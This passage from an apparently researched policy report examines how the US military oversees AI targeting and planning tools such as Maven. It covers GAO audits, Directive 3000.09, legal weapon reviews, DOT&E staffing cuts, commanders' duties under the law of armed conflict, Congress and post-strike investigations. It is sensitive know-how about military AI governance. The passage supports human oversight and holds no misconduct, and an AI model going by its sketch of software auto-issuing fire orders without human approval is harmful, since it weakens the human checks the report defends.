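GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, which is partly a good sign, because testing is meant to find risks. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but someone on each project ought to know who will do that monitoring.

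The CDAO could presumably switch off a faulty function in Maven. Its power over other tools is weaker, because the tenets come from a memo. GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by October 22.

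### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is more formal than the memo but covers fewer tools. The January 2023 version seems to be current, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest in March. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, or by about September 3, and yearly reviews after that. No update appears to have come out by early December.

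Under the directive, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and before deployment, unless it meets a specific exemption, according to Army Recognition. The official in charge of the revision told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon.

Whether this applies to planning software depends on what the software does after it makes a recommendation:

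| What the software does in the three-site strike | Likely status under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Drafts the refuelling schedule | Not a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply |
| Shows a missile crew possible targets, and a person chooses one | Arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing but normally no senior review |
| Chooses the target and orders the launch unless someone objects | An autonomous weapon, which needs senior review unless an exemption applies |

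A tool that only recommends actions probably needs no senior review, however much a commander relies on it. But a change in how a command uses it could make review necessary, without any new purchase. If a command changed Maven's workflow so that fire orders went out automatically after five minutes, the same software would function as an autonomous weapon. Each command should therefore decide who must approve such a change.

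CSIS argues that people still associate the directive with drones and munitions, even though the decision about what to strike is moving into the software that commands them. It wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human involvement. This would close a gap, but it wouldn't cover Maven as long as a person approves each strike. To cover software that recommends targets, the Pentagon would need a different test, such as whether commanders use the output to choose targets.

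According to an article in Just Security, people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and a smaller change, tightening the definitions, would be enough. That may well work for weapons, but clearer definitions won't show how often a planning tool is wrong.

Who checks these tools may soon matter more. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, because the doctrine's new chapter describes the future and the official was describing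 present practice.

### Lawyers review weapons and attacks

US policy requires a legal review before the military acquires a weapon. The reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether forces can aim it at a military target. These questions suit a bomb much better than they suit a program that writes plans, and a planning tool may not count as a weapon.

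The Pentagon's rules for counter-drone equipment are an example of how that label can affect legal review. In a memo signed on September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth set a target of ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting when the lawyers have the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, but if the Pentagon treated planning software the same way, a tool that helps choose hundreds of targets could get less legal review than a single gun.

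The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time on hardware, but for planning software, a new language model should count as a material change.

Legal advisers also review individual attacks. An adviser can object to a strike on the bunker even though the missile passed its own review years ago. The commander can overrule the adviser but takes on more legal risk. The adviser relies on the target file. If a chatbot's guess is listed there as an analyst's finding, as in the case of the Chinese ship, even a careful adviser may reason correctly from false information.

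### DOT&E after the 2025 cuts

Congress set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view of whether new weapons work. For major programmes, the director approves operational test plans, and the Pentagon normally can't move to full production until the director has reported on the results. The director can't order a command to stop using software it already has.

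In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though only 106 were filled at the time. By January 2026, the number had risen to 45, according to the data tables GAO published with its audit of June 30, 2026. The cyber team had nine of its original ten posts, while land warfare had five of its original 19.

The number of programmes on the oversight list fell as well, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload still grew, from about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to almost four in early 2026.

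The remaining specialists told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure workspace it needs for classified systems such as Maven. One of the two directorates that disappeared had handled emerging technologies, so the office may also have lost some of its AI expertise.

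Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes another gap. DOT&E's formal mandate doesn't cover the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to look at more of them. DOT&E's staff fear the services could choose the fast route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

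Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He estimated the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That is more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts, so most of the savings must have come from elsewhere, probably contractors.

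He has also argued more broadly for taking "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk". This can be right when troops have a dangerously slow planning system, since giving them a new one with known faults may be safer than testing it for another two years. But a commander can make that choice only after somebody has found the faults, which is part of DOT&E's job. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had already happened.

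The cuts removed deputy directors who ranked roughly level with two-star generals, which may also have weakened the office's influence. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that such senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

### Whether DOT&E is checking Maven

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among the department-wide or Army programmes, where it would most naturally appear. The report covers other command software, including the Global Command and Control System and the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, so being software doesn't explain Maven's absence.

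The missing entry is weak evidence about what is happening now. The report covers the year to September 2025, before Maven was due to become a program of record. DOT&E also doesn't need to write up every program it oversees. Whether Maven is on the oversight list remains unconfirmed.

A program of record isn't automatically a major programme in the legal sense, so a buyer should ask DOT&E whether Maven is on its current oversight list, whether the director has approved a test plan, and which version the testers used. The answers may be classified, but an official deciding whether to rely on Maven ought to be able to get them.

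The annual report has some encouraging ideas. DOT&E wants to build diagnostics into software, use data from early operations, and survey operators about workload and fatigue. These methods would suit Maven well, but they would require people who understand AI, and the office has fewer people than before.

### What the law expects of a commander

If a tool reaches combat without a thorough test, the commander becomes the main check. The law of armed conflict leaves the decision with people, whatever software helped them make it. In the three-site strike, the commander would have to:

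- Attack only military targets, with real grounds for believing that the weapons store is one
- Call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage
- Take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and stop if it becomes clear that the site is protected

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules in detail. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding.

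None of this sets a minimum accuracy for software. A commander may rely on Maven as on a human analyst, provided the reliance is reasonable, and an investigator should judge the decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Whether a check is feasible depends on the situation. If the only image of the weapons store is seven years old and a new one takes ten minutes to get, skipping the check would be hard to defend when the strike is tomorrow. If launchers at the site are firing on friendly troops, ten minutes may be too long.

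An honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a war crime, even if civilians die, but ignoring a warning is much harder to defend. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, an investigator would need to know what the alerts contained and what the commanders did to check the intelligence.

Commanders can meet these duties only if they know where a tool fails. An officer who doesn't know that a vision model performs badly in deserts has no reason to double-check its labels there. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that human control requires an understanding of a system's limits, which comes from development, rigorous testing and training. Cuts to testing therefore also make it harder for commanders to meet their legal duties.

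A commander can act faster than any of the other checkers. He or she can stop a strike with one order, or have the staff plan by hand for the rest of the day. But the commander is also under pressure to hit more targets, and may have asked for the tool. NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable for some uses of AI, but that passage is about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, so it adds little on targeting.

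### Congress and its auditors

Congress can stop the use of a tool by banning it or refusing to pay for it, but it is more likely to demand information. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The defence act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to report waivers of the directive and ordered a team to develop a common way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. This could help in assessing Maven if the team examines the models inside it.

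The main proposal for 2027 in this area, Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill, would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth is pursuing a similar command and wants it in place by October 2027. As of early December, support in the final bill looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

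Such a command would test equipment that it also wants to use. The services already run their own operational tests, but DOT&E is supposed to provide an independent view of the major ones. If Congress creates the command, it should also decide whether DOT&E will oversee the command's tests. It isn't clear that planning tools would belong to the new command.

A change to DOT&E's mandate would probably matter more for tools like Maven. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee the fast acquisition route. It also asked whether DOT&E has enough say over its staffing and whether it needs its own store of test data. None of these is a formal recommendation, and GAO can't force Congress or the Pentagon to act on them.

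Congress sometimes struggles even to get an answer. Lawmakers had asked DOT&E to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending act, on the effects of its reorganisation, but it had not done so by May. On September 21, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies might be putting faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of governance. Letters like this one, or Senator Kaine's about Minab, put questions on the record. To compel an answer, a committee must issue a subpoena, which usually requires majority support.

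### Investigations after harm

An investigation comes too late for the people already hurt, but it can examine records that no earlier checker had a reason to open. Its independence depends on who runs it and who controls the report. An outside general led the Minab inquiry, but the Pentagon decides when to publish the report.

The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent and could examine many strikes at once to look for errors that staff repeat. The defence secretary can block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational or intelligence information, but has to tell Congress. The inspector general can recommend that a command stop using a tool but can't order it to.

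Investigators will need a record of what the staff saw. For each recommendation, the tool should store the model version, the age of the data, any warnings, and who approved or overrode the recommendation. The buyer has to require this in the contract, along with government custody of the logs, because the supplier may be under investigation itself. If the log contains only the final approval, investigators can't tell whether an officer dismissed a warning or no warning appeared.
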